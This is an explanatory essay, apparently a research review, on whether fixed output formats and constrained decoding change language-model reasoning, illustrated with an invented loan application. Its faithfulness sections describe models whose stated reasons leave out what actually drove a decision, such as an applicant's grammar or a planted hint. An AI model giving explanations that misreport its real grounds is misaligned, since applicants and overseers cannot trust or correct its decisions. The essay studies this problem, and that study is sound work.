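# Does Requiring Explanations in a Fixed Format Change the Reasoning Being Explained?

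## What a required format is, and three ways to test its effect

People and machines that make decisions about others often have to explain those decisions in a set form. A bank ticks reasons on a refusal notice. A company that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, may have it answer in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields that other programs can read. A format requirement is a rule that an explanation must use set fields, follow a set order, or take its reasons from a fixed list. A schema is the exact specification of which fields must appear and what each may contain. People disagree about whether such a rule changes how decisions are made or only how they are reported.

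The examples all use one invented case. Maria Velez asks a lender for $6,000 to replace her car. She earns $41,000 a year, has held her job for five months, spends 44 percent of her income on existing debts and missed two card payments last winter. The lender must grant or refuse the loan. Whoever decides must complete a form by giving up to four reasons from a list, the evidence in the file for each reason, and then the decision.

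The form has a close counterpart in the United States, where a lender that refuses consumer credit has a legal duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes sample notices. The first, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lists 23 reasons to tick, among them "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", and ends with a line for "other". The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Unlike the invented form, the real notice goes out only after an adverse decision and has no field for evidence.

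A loan officer can follow this rule by hand, and a language model can follow it if the lender supplies the application as text along with the schema. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) contains a prompt of roughly this type. It gives the model the role of a loan expert who writes to the applicant and, if the loan is refused, lists the main reasons in plain language. The prompt is for a second attempt, in which the model learns that its earlier decision was wrong, diagnoses the mistake and decides again. The model must then write to the applicant as though this were the first evaluation, so the instructions keep part of the process out of the explanation.

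### How required text can affect a decision

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the probability of an answer *Y*, made up of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, as a product:

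P(*Y* | *x*, *R*) = P(*s*₁ | *x*, *R*) × P(*s*₂ | *x*, *R*, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₜ | *x*, *R*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *R* is any reasoning the model wrote before the answer. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so what the model writes in earlier fields of a form can affect its decision. Suppose a model given only Velez's application would assign "refuse" a probability of 0.55. Once it has filled in "delinquent past or present credit obligations" and cited the two missed payments, the probability of "refuse" in the decision field might be 0.8. If it had begun with her steady income, the probability might be 0.4. The formula allows this influence but doesn't guarantee it, since the probability could also stay at 0.55 whatever the reasons field contains.

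The order of the fields therefore matters. If the decision comes first, the reasons cannot affect it, because the model, unlike a loan officer, cannot go back and change what it has written. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, includes a schema for algebra problems that puts a list of explained steps before the final answer. But the output does not always follow the schema's order. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, required fields come out before optional ones. If a lender's schema listed optional reasons before a required decision, the model would still write the decision first.

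Developers often enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would violate the schema. The schema can also influence the model before it writes the first field. Anthropic, for example, adds an instruction to the prompt that explains the expected format.

The model may also write other text before it fills in the form. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that it improves accuracy and can show how the model reached its answer, so long as it reflects the actual process. Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought written in a separate space before the visible output, where the schema doesn't apply. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this space a "scratchpad". In vLLM, a program for running language models,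 the user's schema constrains the final output but not the thinking, according to the developers' example code, *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning*.

Hidden reasoning is now common. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, customers cannot switch it off on several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and they see at most a summary of the raw text. Anthropic also advises against a schema field for the model's step-by-step reasoning, because such a field might lead the model to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

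With the loan form, the model may go through Velez's file at length in *R*, decide to refuse, and only then write the first reason. The reasons still come before the decision on the form, but the model has already made the decision in *R*. If so, the completed form is a post-hoc report, an explanation that was written after the decision and played no part in it. A model without a scratchpad may instead be made to write schema text before it has finished reasoning, which *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) calls "premature serialization."

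### Form and content

Requirements on form, such as braces, headings and field names, differ from requirements on content, such as a rule that the decider must address income, debt and payment history. Lee and colleagues treat a format constraint as purely a matter of presentation, which should leave performance unchanged, and then measure how much performance actually changes.

Nguyen and colleagues make finer distinctions. A format constraint enforces the structure of the output, a validity constraint rules out answers that cannot be right, such as text where a number belongs, and a reasoning constraint restricts how the answer is reached. The loan form imposes all three. The decision has its own field, must be either "grant" or "refuse", and must come after the decider has given evidence for each reason.

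Most real schemas mix form and content in this way, and the mixture is probably easiest to miss in a closed list of reasons, because the list looks like layout. A loan officer who turned Velez down for a reason not on the list cannot record it, and may tick whatever comes nearest. The CFPB foresaw this problem with its own checklist. A creditor that considers only references from banks, and disregards those from finance companies, should write "insufficient bank references". Ticking "insufficient credit references" as the closest match does not satisfy the rule.

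The mixture also makes experiments harder to interpret. If decisions under the full loan form differ from decisions under a simple yes-or-no request, the cause could be the JSON, the list or the demand for evidence. To isolate the effect of layout, a researcher has to change only the layout and keep the questions the same.

### Three tests

**Remove the requirement and compare the decisions.** The lender takes 1,000 past applications and has the model decide each one twice, once with the form and once with a simple request to grant or refuse. (Loan officers would remember the applications, so the lender would split the applications at random between two groups of officers.) The difference in decisions is the effect of the requirement. Because models usually pick tokens partly at random, the lender also needs to count how many decisions change when it runs the same prompt again.

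*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI systems, has a design similar to this one, but it varies whether the instructions ask for reasoning, not the schema. A model acts as a loan underwriter under instructions that differ in only one passage. In one condition, the passage is "Decide directly"; in another, it tells the model to reason step by step about qualifications, risks and fit before deciding. Because the length of an instruction might itself affect the decision, the test also includes a control passage of almost equal length (107 characters against 101) that doesn't ask for reasoning.

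When the right answers are known, researchers usually compare accuracy. Lee and colleagues define the format tax as performance with free-form output minus performance with the required format, measured in percentage points for accuracy. The form can change individual decisions even when the tax is zero. If it made 40 correct decisions wrong and 40 wrong ones correct, accuracy would stay the same, but 80 applicants would receive a different answer.

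**One test is to edit the completed form and check whether the decision changes.** The lender deletes the missed payments from Velez's form, leaves her application unchanged, and asks the model to decide again from both. The more decisions change under such edits, the more they depend on the form. The result can be hard to interpret because the lender may not know whether the decision should change. Velez's debts might justify refusal on their own, in which case the lender can't tell from an unchanged decision whether the model relied on the form.

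Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the form. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false, and the weighted items add up to the grade, so each edited rubric has exactly one correct grade. They also check whether the answer agrees with the form before and after the edit. Agreement before the edit is weak evidence that the model used the form, because it may have worked out the answer directly from the input and filled in a rubric that happens to match.

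A finer measure is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. Resck and colleagues measure this after they cut a chain of thought to its first third, replace it with dots, paraphrase part of it, or swap one word for its antonym. The drop in confidence is Δ*p* = *z* − *z*′, where *z* is the probability of the original answer with the chain intact and *z*′ is its probability after the edit. If removing the missed payments from Velez's form lowers the probability of "refuse" from 0.90 to 0.60, Δ*p* is 0.30, although the decision has not changed.

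**One test is to vary a factor secretly and see whether the form mentions it.** This tests how accurately the stated reasons identify the factors that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who applied for a $3,064 loan. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English, citing low debts and a stable profession. It rejected an application with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, saying the credit score was too low. The quoted reasoning doesn't mention the quality of the English in either case. A single pair could differ by chance, so a proper test needs many pairs.

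The usual laboratory version adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". As Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and count how many of its explanations mention the hint. The result depends on what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares a keyword search, which accepts any reference to the hint, with a model judge, which checks whether the explanation uses the hint as a reason. The overall rate of faithful explanations varied by 12.9 percentage points across the classifiers in that comparison.

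This test is the closest of the three to what US credit law requires. The CFPB says a creditor's stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

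### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Suppose that the lender's model refuses 300 of the 1,000 applications without the form and 260 with it, because the evidence field leads it to consider payment records it otherwise overlooks. The form has changed the decisions, and perhaps improved them. The lender then adds spelling mistakes to the same applications. Refusals with the form rise to 320, but the completed forms still cite debts and length of employment rather than the spelling mistakes. The form therefore affects the model's decisions but misreports what caused some of them.

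An explanation can also be accurate when it is produced after the decision. When a lender refuses an applicant based on a credit score, one method the CFPB accepts for choosing which reasons to give is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed. The lender identifies these reasons after calculating the scores, so the notice is a post-hoc report, but that does not show that it is false.

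A decision can also depend on an explanation that gives an inaccurate account of what influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence on the answer without mentioning the hint. In the loan case, an applicant's clumsy English might lead the model to enter "temporary or irregular employment" for an ordinary new job, and the model might then refuse the loan because of that entry. Correcting the entry would change the decision, even though the applicant's English appears nowhere on the form.

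Filling in a form can also improve a model's answers even when they don't depend on what the model wrote in it. When Somov and colleagues had models check statements against tables, writing a query first raised average accuracy from 41 to 49 percent. But the answer matched the query both before and after an edit in only about 22 percent of cases.

### Four views

Some researchers think fixed formats make reasoning worse. They expect a model that must fit its reasoning into the lender's fields while it is still deciding on the loan to make a worse decision than one that can write freely.

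Others reply that the accuracy losses come from poor design, such as a schema that leaves no room to reason before the decision. They expect a better format to give the lender usable records with almost no loss of accuracy.

The idea that having to give reasons improves decisions has older roots in law and psychology. A loan officer who knows she must state her reasons and point to evidence will read the file more carefully and drop reasons she could not defend.

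Sceptics answer that the officer or the model first decides, on whatever grounds, and then picks acceptable reasons from the list to fit the decision, so the requirement changes the paperwork but not the lending.

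## The view that fixed formats make reasoning worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five language models the same problems under three levels of format restriction. At the strictest level, they used JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, presumably by constrained decoding. At the middle level, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML, but no software enforced the format. At the loosest level, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer into the required format.

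On reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the restrictions tightened. Tam and colleagues also separated a bare request for JSON from a request that spelled out a schema, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
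| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Claude 3 Haiku's sharp drop is the most striking result but probably the least reliable. About 60 percent of its JSON answers on this test contained parsing errors, and its score with the schema had a standard deviation of 23 points across nine wordings of the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25-point drop is better evidence because almost all of its JSON could be parsed.

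Even in 2024, the pattern did not hold for every task. When a model had to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases or sort a paragraph into one of five categories, JSON mode often did as well as free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest JSON mode helped by ruling out answers that weren't on the list. Critics have objected to the study's prompts, and all the models it tested are now old. The case for this view therefore rests mainly on a theory of how formats affect a model and on experiments from 2026.

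### How masking distorts the output

Researchers who tried to explain the losses looked first at constrained decoding. Besides blocking the tokens that the schema forbids, the software scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add to one:

P_masked(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) = P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) × 1[*x*ₜ is allowed] / *Z*ₜ

The bracket equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and *Z*ₜ is the total probability that the model gave the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if some valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. The calculation leaves out how likely the model is to go on to write such an output.

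Suppose a lender uses a short list of reasons that includes "short credit history" and "missed payments" but has no entry for time in a job. An applicant, Maria Velez, has held her job for five months. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to the token "Short", because it would most likely continue with "time in job", and 0.1 to "Missed". The list allows both tokens, since each begins an entry. But the model would write "credit history" after "Short" only 1 percent of the time, while it would write "payments" after "Missed" 90 percent of the time.

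With masking, the model picks "Short" 90 percent of the time. The mask then blocks "time in job", and the form records a short credit history, which nothing in Velez's file supports. Suppose the software could instead draw from all valid entries in proportion to the probability the model gives each whole entry. "Short credit history" has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "missed payments" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false entry would appear 0.009 / 0.099 of the time, or about 9 percent.

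*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how masking can distort a model's output. A grammar, or formal set of rules for valid output, accepts 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, for a total of 17 strings. A model that gives every five-digit string equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time, because half of its first digits are 0 and the mask then leaves only one way to continue. Multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish validly after it would correct this exactly. Nobody can compute that chance for realistic grammars, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence,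 and took at most 1.25 times as long. The tests covered logical formulas and database queries, and measured closeness to the model's own distribution rather than accuracy.

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that accuracy can also drop significantly when software enforces a grammar whose symbols don't line up with the model's tokens. For example, a model may normally write a quotation mark and the comma after it as one token. Software that requires two separate tokens forces the model to produce an unfamiliar sequence.

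These distortions don't by themselves show that masking makes answers worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the schema, masking can't make that answer less likely. Its new probability is its old one divided by *Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ, and no *Z* exceeds 1. If "missed payments" is the right entry for Velez, the model writes it 9 percent of the time without masking and 10 percent with it. Sampling valid entries in proportion to their original probabilities would raise the figure to 91 percent.

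The proof, however, counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. An unconstrained model that writes "Short time in job" therefore fails, although a human reader would learn more from that answer than from an invented credit history. The proof also holds the reasoning fixed. When the model has to reason in the required format, the mask and the format can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect can then be positive or negative.

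### Forms with no room to reason

A separate argument is that a fixed format can limit how much a model computes before it answers. Most language models are transformers, which run a fixed number of layers for each token they write. Some problems need more steps than those layers provide. A model can take the extra steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but it can't do this if the format accepts only the final answer.

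Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem in *CRANE*. Their Proposition 3.1 states that if a grammar has a finite number of valid outputs, such as "yes" and "no", a threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce whatever a model outputs under that grammar. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. The problems that these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

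Some easily stated problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. This problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If TC⁰ and NL differ, as most theorists believe, no fixed model restricted to "yes" or "no" can answer correctly for maps of every size. Yet earlier work showed that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if it can write roughly one token per step of the computation. So a grammar that forbids written work would prevent a model from solving some problems it could otherwise solve.

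The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, chooses its tokens deterministically, and uses arithmetic whose precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length. It also assumes that the set of valid outputs is finite, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it extends to grammars that allow infinitely many.

The loan form meets that condition if it has only a grant-or-refuse box and up to four reasons from a list of 23. It then has about 22,000 possible outputs, ignoring the order of the reasons, so the theorem applies. If the form also has a free-text field for evidence with no length limit, the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't cover a model that has reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before it starts on the form.

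Even where the theorem applies, it may not matter much for lending. A traditional credit scorecard adds up weighted points for income, debts and payment history and compares the total with a cut-off, which threshold circuits are good at. If assessing Velez took no more than this, a model could do it without writing anything down. The theorem matters when the decision takes a long chain of dependent steps.

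Banerjee and colleagues' own experiment fits this account. They gave nine models math problems with symbols in place of numbers and asked for a formula. When a grammar restricted the models to the formula alone, eight of the nine scored within two points of what they had scored with a short, unrestricted answer. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy above the constrained score by up to eight points, although two models gained nothing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, averaged 25 tokens and 22 percent accuracy under the grammar, compared with 129 tokens and 26 percent when it could reason first. Most of these models therefore lost accuracy because they had no room to reason, and the grammar's syntax rules did little harm.

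### The request costs more than the enforcement

Many schemas do have a field for reasoning, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a loss from those, but Lee and colleagues found one. They tested six open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Each model answered in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. Every schema put a reasoning section before the answer.

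Accuracy was significantly lower with the format in 72 of the 144 comparisons with free-form output, and significantly higher in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would have produced only about seven significant differences, split about evenly between losses and gains. Averaged over all the tests, models answered 61.5 percent correctly in free form, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when constrained decoding also enforced it.

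Some of the losses that other studies report may come from scoring errors. Lee and colleagues at first used a program to extract the answers to the math problems, but it missed many correct answers because of the markup around them. When they used a language model as judge instead, the average loss on math shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so the program's errors had inflated the loss by about half.

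The design also separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. A model received the same prompt twice, once with masking and once without, so that only the decoder differed. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without masking. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 56 to 92 percent, but it did not improve the answers in them.

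If this is right, most research on better decoders addresses the smaller part of the problem. The view would also apply where no special software is used. A lender that only asks a model to reply in a certain format, and checks the form afterwards, would still cause most of the harm to the model's reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments with eleven open models. Models that reasoned inside JSON often did worse than models that reasoned freely. But when the prompt and the expected format were the same, constraints that enforced the format and excluded impossible answers raised accuracy.

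Verma (2026) disagrees in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. There, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The two sets of figures conflict less than the chapter's title suggests. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found that enforcement lowered its score by about two points on average, close to Verma's figure. Most of Verma's evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The decoder probably harms some models seriously and others very little. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case outside their main sample, where constrained decoding in XML lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on the math problems by 59 points.

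### Shorter answers

Lee and colleagues suggest that requiring braces and field names may make a model worse at math because its answers get shorter. They paired about 110,000 answers in a required format with free-form answers to the same questions. The formatted answer was shorter in 71 percent of the pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly in free form and counted how many it got wrong with the format. The overall error rate on these questions was 24 percent without constrained decoding and 26 percent with it. This error rate was lowest where the two answers were about the same length and rose above 40 percent where the format had shortened the answer most. All six models showed this pattern, with or without constrained decoding. A model that writes its reasoning into a field labelled "reasoning" seems to write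 less of it, and may leave out steps it needs.

Two features of the data weaken this explanation. First, the error rate also rose above 40 percent where the format had made the answer much longer, which a shortage of space for reasoning doesn't predict. Any large change in length may just mean that the model approached the problem differently. Second, the models sampled their tokens partly at random and gave only one answer per question in each condition, so some correct answers would have become wrong on a second free-form attempt. The rates of 24 and 26 percent therefore overstate the format's effect. The fall in average accuracy is a safer measure, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

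Formats also affected work with no single right answer. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, another model rated the results 5 to 16 points lower than free-form writing. In case the markup itself had lowered the scores, the researchers removed it and had the plain prose judged again. It still scored 4 to 16 points lower. This is relevant to a lender that wants its model to explain a refusal to Velez in clear language, though a short notice is much easier to write.

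### Complex schemas and limited capacity

Prompts that describe a format also tend to be longer and to demand more content. *Capacity, Not Format* separates these factors with a prose control. One prompt, 82 characters long, told the model to think step by step and give a number. A second, of 1,774 characters, set out a JSON schema with fields for an understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A third, of 1,280 characters, requested nearly the same analysis in ordinary prose, so the difference in results between it and the JSON prompt is almost entirely due to layout.

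On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini answered 62.3 percent correctly with the short prompt, 53.7 percent with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3 percent with JSON. The longer instructions therefore account for about 9 of the 28 points lost and the JSON structure for about 19.

Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to lose even more, falling from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, but about half of its JSON answers hit the 2,048-token limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0 percent, a loss of only 4.7 points. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its result is better evidence that fixed formats make reasoning worse.

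The study also varied how elaborate the schema was. In this run, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 percent in free form. It scored 58.3 percent with a light schema, which had a single field for reasoning; 47.1 percent with a medium one, which split the reasoning into structured steps; and 36.3 percent with the full nested schema. The number of fields, the depth of nesting and the length of the prompt all increased together, so their effects can't be separated. But the results count against the strongest version of the view, since JSON with one open field for reasoning lowered this model's score by less than a point.

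An answer-only schema hurt accuracy in a different way. GPT-4o scored 17 percent when the JSON had room only for the answer, and 59 percent when it had one reasoning field. The worst result came from forced function calling, a mode in which the model must return the inputs for a piece of software instead of a normal reply. GPT-4o-mini answered 10 percent of the problems correctly in this mode, against 60 percent in free form, and wrote less than half as many tokens. This result matters in practice because developers widely use function calling to connect models to other programs. But the cause seems to be the one in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem, since the models in effect submitted their answers without reasoning.

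*Capacity, Not Format* attributes the whole pattern to limited capacity. To write valid JSON, a model must keep track of brackets, quotation marks, field order and types while it solves the problem. A model with enough capacity can do both, but a model near its limit does one of them worse. On easy grade-school problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points in any of the four models tested. On the hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without JSON. On problems that both Sonnet and Haiku got right, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, which would leave Sonnet more room for the schema.

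The explanation is plausible, but nobody has observed this capacity directly. The study estimates it from a model's accuracy on other tests or from the number of tokens it uses. Because the four models are closed, the claim that formatting competes with reasoning is still an inference from their behavior. The results for Sonnet are also less stable than the main figures suggest. Two later runs with the full schema gave 60 and 63 percent, compared with 93 in an earlier run. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes this to changes in Anthropic's serving system. That may be correct, but an unexplained drop of 30 points is as large as the effects the study set out to measure.

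### Valid forms with wrong contents

If limited capacity is the problem, very small models should lose the most accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, on short synthetic problems such as two-step sums and keeping track of who holds a key. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5 percent of the outputs matched the schema and 19.7 percent contained the right answer. When constrained decoding enforced a schema with only an answer field, every output was valid but 11.0 percent were right. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent.

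Many of the right answers under the looser method came in broken JSON that other software couldn't have used. If those count as failures, the two methods' averages are almost level, at 12.0 and 11.0 percent. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate with the constraint because it wrote JSON so poorly without it.

Ray's second experiment avoids the difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid under both methods. The share of correct entries was 91.5 percent without enforcement and 48.0 percent with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid entry for 180 minutes.

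This is hard to call worse reasoning, because the request stated the length of the meeting and the model only had to copy it. A fault in how the masking software handled numbers might have the same effect. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran the model, so the software clearly matters. Whatever the cause, a lender may act on the error. A form that gives Velez's time in her job as 50 months instead of 5 passes every automatic check, whereas a broken form stops the process and somebody looks at it.

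### Lower accuracy and different reasoning

These experiments mostly measure accuracy on problems with known answers, while Velez's loan application has no known correct answer. The lender may learn in three years whether she repaid, but only if it grants the loan. A fall in accuracy on math problems suggests that a complicated form could also harm decisions like hers, but it doesn't show how often or in whose favor.

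A lower score also doesn't show whether the model reasoned differently. It may have used the same method but stopped too early or made more mistakes, or it may have used a different method. *Capacity, Not Format* offers some evidence from 81 problems that three models solved in free form but got wrong with the full JSON schema. The models left out reasoning in 30 cases, made an arithmetic error in 22 and took a wrong approach in 21. GPT-4o mostly used a sound method but miscalculated, while Haiku mostly skipped steps, probably in part because of its low token limit.

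In this research, the clearest case of a format changing a model's method is one where accuracy improved. On the logic puzzles, Lee and colleagues noticed that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano tended to open its free-form answers with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. Early mistakes in the table spread to the rest of the answer. When the prompt asked for JSON with a reasoning field, the model worked through the clues in order, and its accuracy rose by about eight points.

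## The view that a well-designed format costs little

If asking Nemotron for JSON can raise its accuracy by eight points, the losses elsewhere may come from how people design formats. Will Kurt makes this case against Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt writes for .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, so Kurt has a commercial interest in the answer. But anyone can check Kurt's main complaints against the 12 gigabytes of data that Tam and colleagues published.

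The complaints centre on a puzzle called Last Letter, in which a model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B solved about 70 percent of these puzzles in free text and fewer than 10 percent in JSON mode. The free-text prompt included instructions to think step by step and on how to word the final answer. The JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but not the name of a tool, the schema or any mention of JSON.

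Kurt also objects to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, pick the final answer out of each free-text response. In one set of recorded responses, a strict text search for the wording the prompt required gave a score of 35 percent, while Claude's reading gave 57 percent. The difference came from answers such as "e-S-S-E", which a person would accept. But a more flexible search gave 61 percent, so the second model hadn't inflated the free-text score. The objection matters more for a lender whose software has to read the answers, since free text adds the work of extracting them.

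Kurt then ran three of the tasks again on Llama 3 8B, with these percentages correct:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 77 | 78 |
| Last Letter | 73 | 77 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41 | 44 |

The math result is the most damaging to the original study. The model's free-text scores were almost the same in both tests, but it scored 49 percent when Tam and colleagues set out a JSON schema in the prompt and 78 percent when Kurt used a new prompt and an enforced schema.

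Still, the reruns don't justify Kurt's conclusion that structured output improves performance. The 73 percent for Last Letter comes from a run in which the prompt asked for JSON but no software enforced it; free text scored 66 percent. The rise from 73 to 77 therefore measures only the effect of enforcement, and it amounts to six puzzles out of 150. The rise from 66 to 77 does compare free text with JSON, but the prompts differed, which is the fault Kurt found in the original study. Kurt also capped the reasoning at 250 characters, which is enough to list four letters but makes the result a poor guide to problems that need a page of working.

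Nguyen and colleagues report results for newer models on the same puzzle, and their scores show that wording can matter a great deal. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 22 percent in free text and 69 percent in constrained JSON. The larger Qwen3.5-9B averaged 86 percent in free text and 77 percent in JSON. For each model, the lower score had a standard deviation of 27 to 30 points across prompts and random seeds, while the higher one varied by only one or two. A researcher who tried a single pair of prompts could have found either format ahead.

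Kurt's advice to show the model what you want is sensible, but better prompts don't always remove the loss. Lee and colleagues gave their open models the schema, two worked examples, or both, and most of the loss remained. On competition math problems answered in JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.4 points with the schema, 6.4 with the examples, and 11.5 with both.

### A study with matched prompts

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, took more care to make the prompts equal. Their plain-text prompt asked GPT-4o for "the reasoning steps leading to the final conclusion" and a final answer. The JSON, XML and YAML prompts used the same words, with one field for each part. GPT-4o answered questions from eight datasets in all four formats and in five roles, including a math teacher, a chef and a detective. The researchers varied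 the roles to separate the effect of the format from that of other instructions.

For each role, the researchers compared GPT-4o's answers to the same questions with and without the format. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the format makes no difference, these should split about evenly between questions it got right only with the format and questions it got right only without it. The researchers combined the results for the five roles into a single *p*-value, the probability of differences at least this large if the format had no effect. They tested the effect of the roles in a similar way and, where both role and format mattered, checked whether the two were associated.

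The format had no significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets in three formats), each counted once at a significance threshold of 0.05 and once at 0.1. At 0.05, the format had a significant effect in two of the 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2 to 96.5 percent, while YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0 to 97.7 percent.

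A weak test can also miss a real effect. One dataset had only 40 questions, and although accuracy on it rose from 25 to 33 percent with JSON, the difference was not statistically significant. On three others, GPT-4o got at least 94 percent right in free text, so the problems may have been too easy for a format to interfere.

The most useful results come from two datasets about lending, each with 1,782 items. GPT-4o checked statements that language models had made about loan applicants, such as that a low installment rate implies bad credit. When it judged whether a statement fitted the facts, it was right 69 percent of the time in free text and 69 to 71 percent in the three formats. This is fairly good evidence that a two-field format wouldn't harm a similar check on Maria Velez's application. When it judged whether a factor implied good or bad credit, it scored below 50 percent in every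 format, which is no better than guessing, so a format could hardly have made it worse.

Format affected some other models more. On tracking shuffled objects, JSON lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 98.5 to 85.9 percent, a much larger drop than the older GPT-4o's. Yuan and colleagues found no effect on OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, on any of the three datasets they gave it. Among four smaller models, formats lowered accuracy on grade-school math in 10 of 12 comparisons, though most of the differences were not significant.

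The largest of those losses was in Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 84 to 60 percent in JSON, even counting only valid outputs. No software enforced the format, so the loss came from the request alone. Verma measured a loss of about the same size in the same model but traced it to enforcement. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had the model turn restaurant orders into JSON and found no loss from enforcement. The share of correct orders rose from 31.7 to 36.0 percent, which could be chance. A required format can clearly hurt Llama 3.1 8B, but whether the loss comes from the request or from enforcement seems to depend on the task, the prompt and the software.

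### Models that lose nothing, and some that gain

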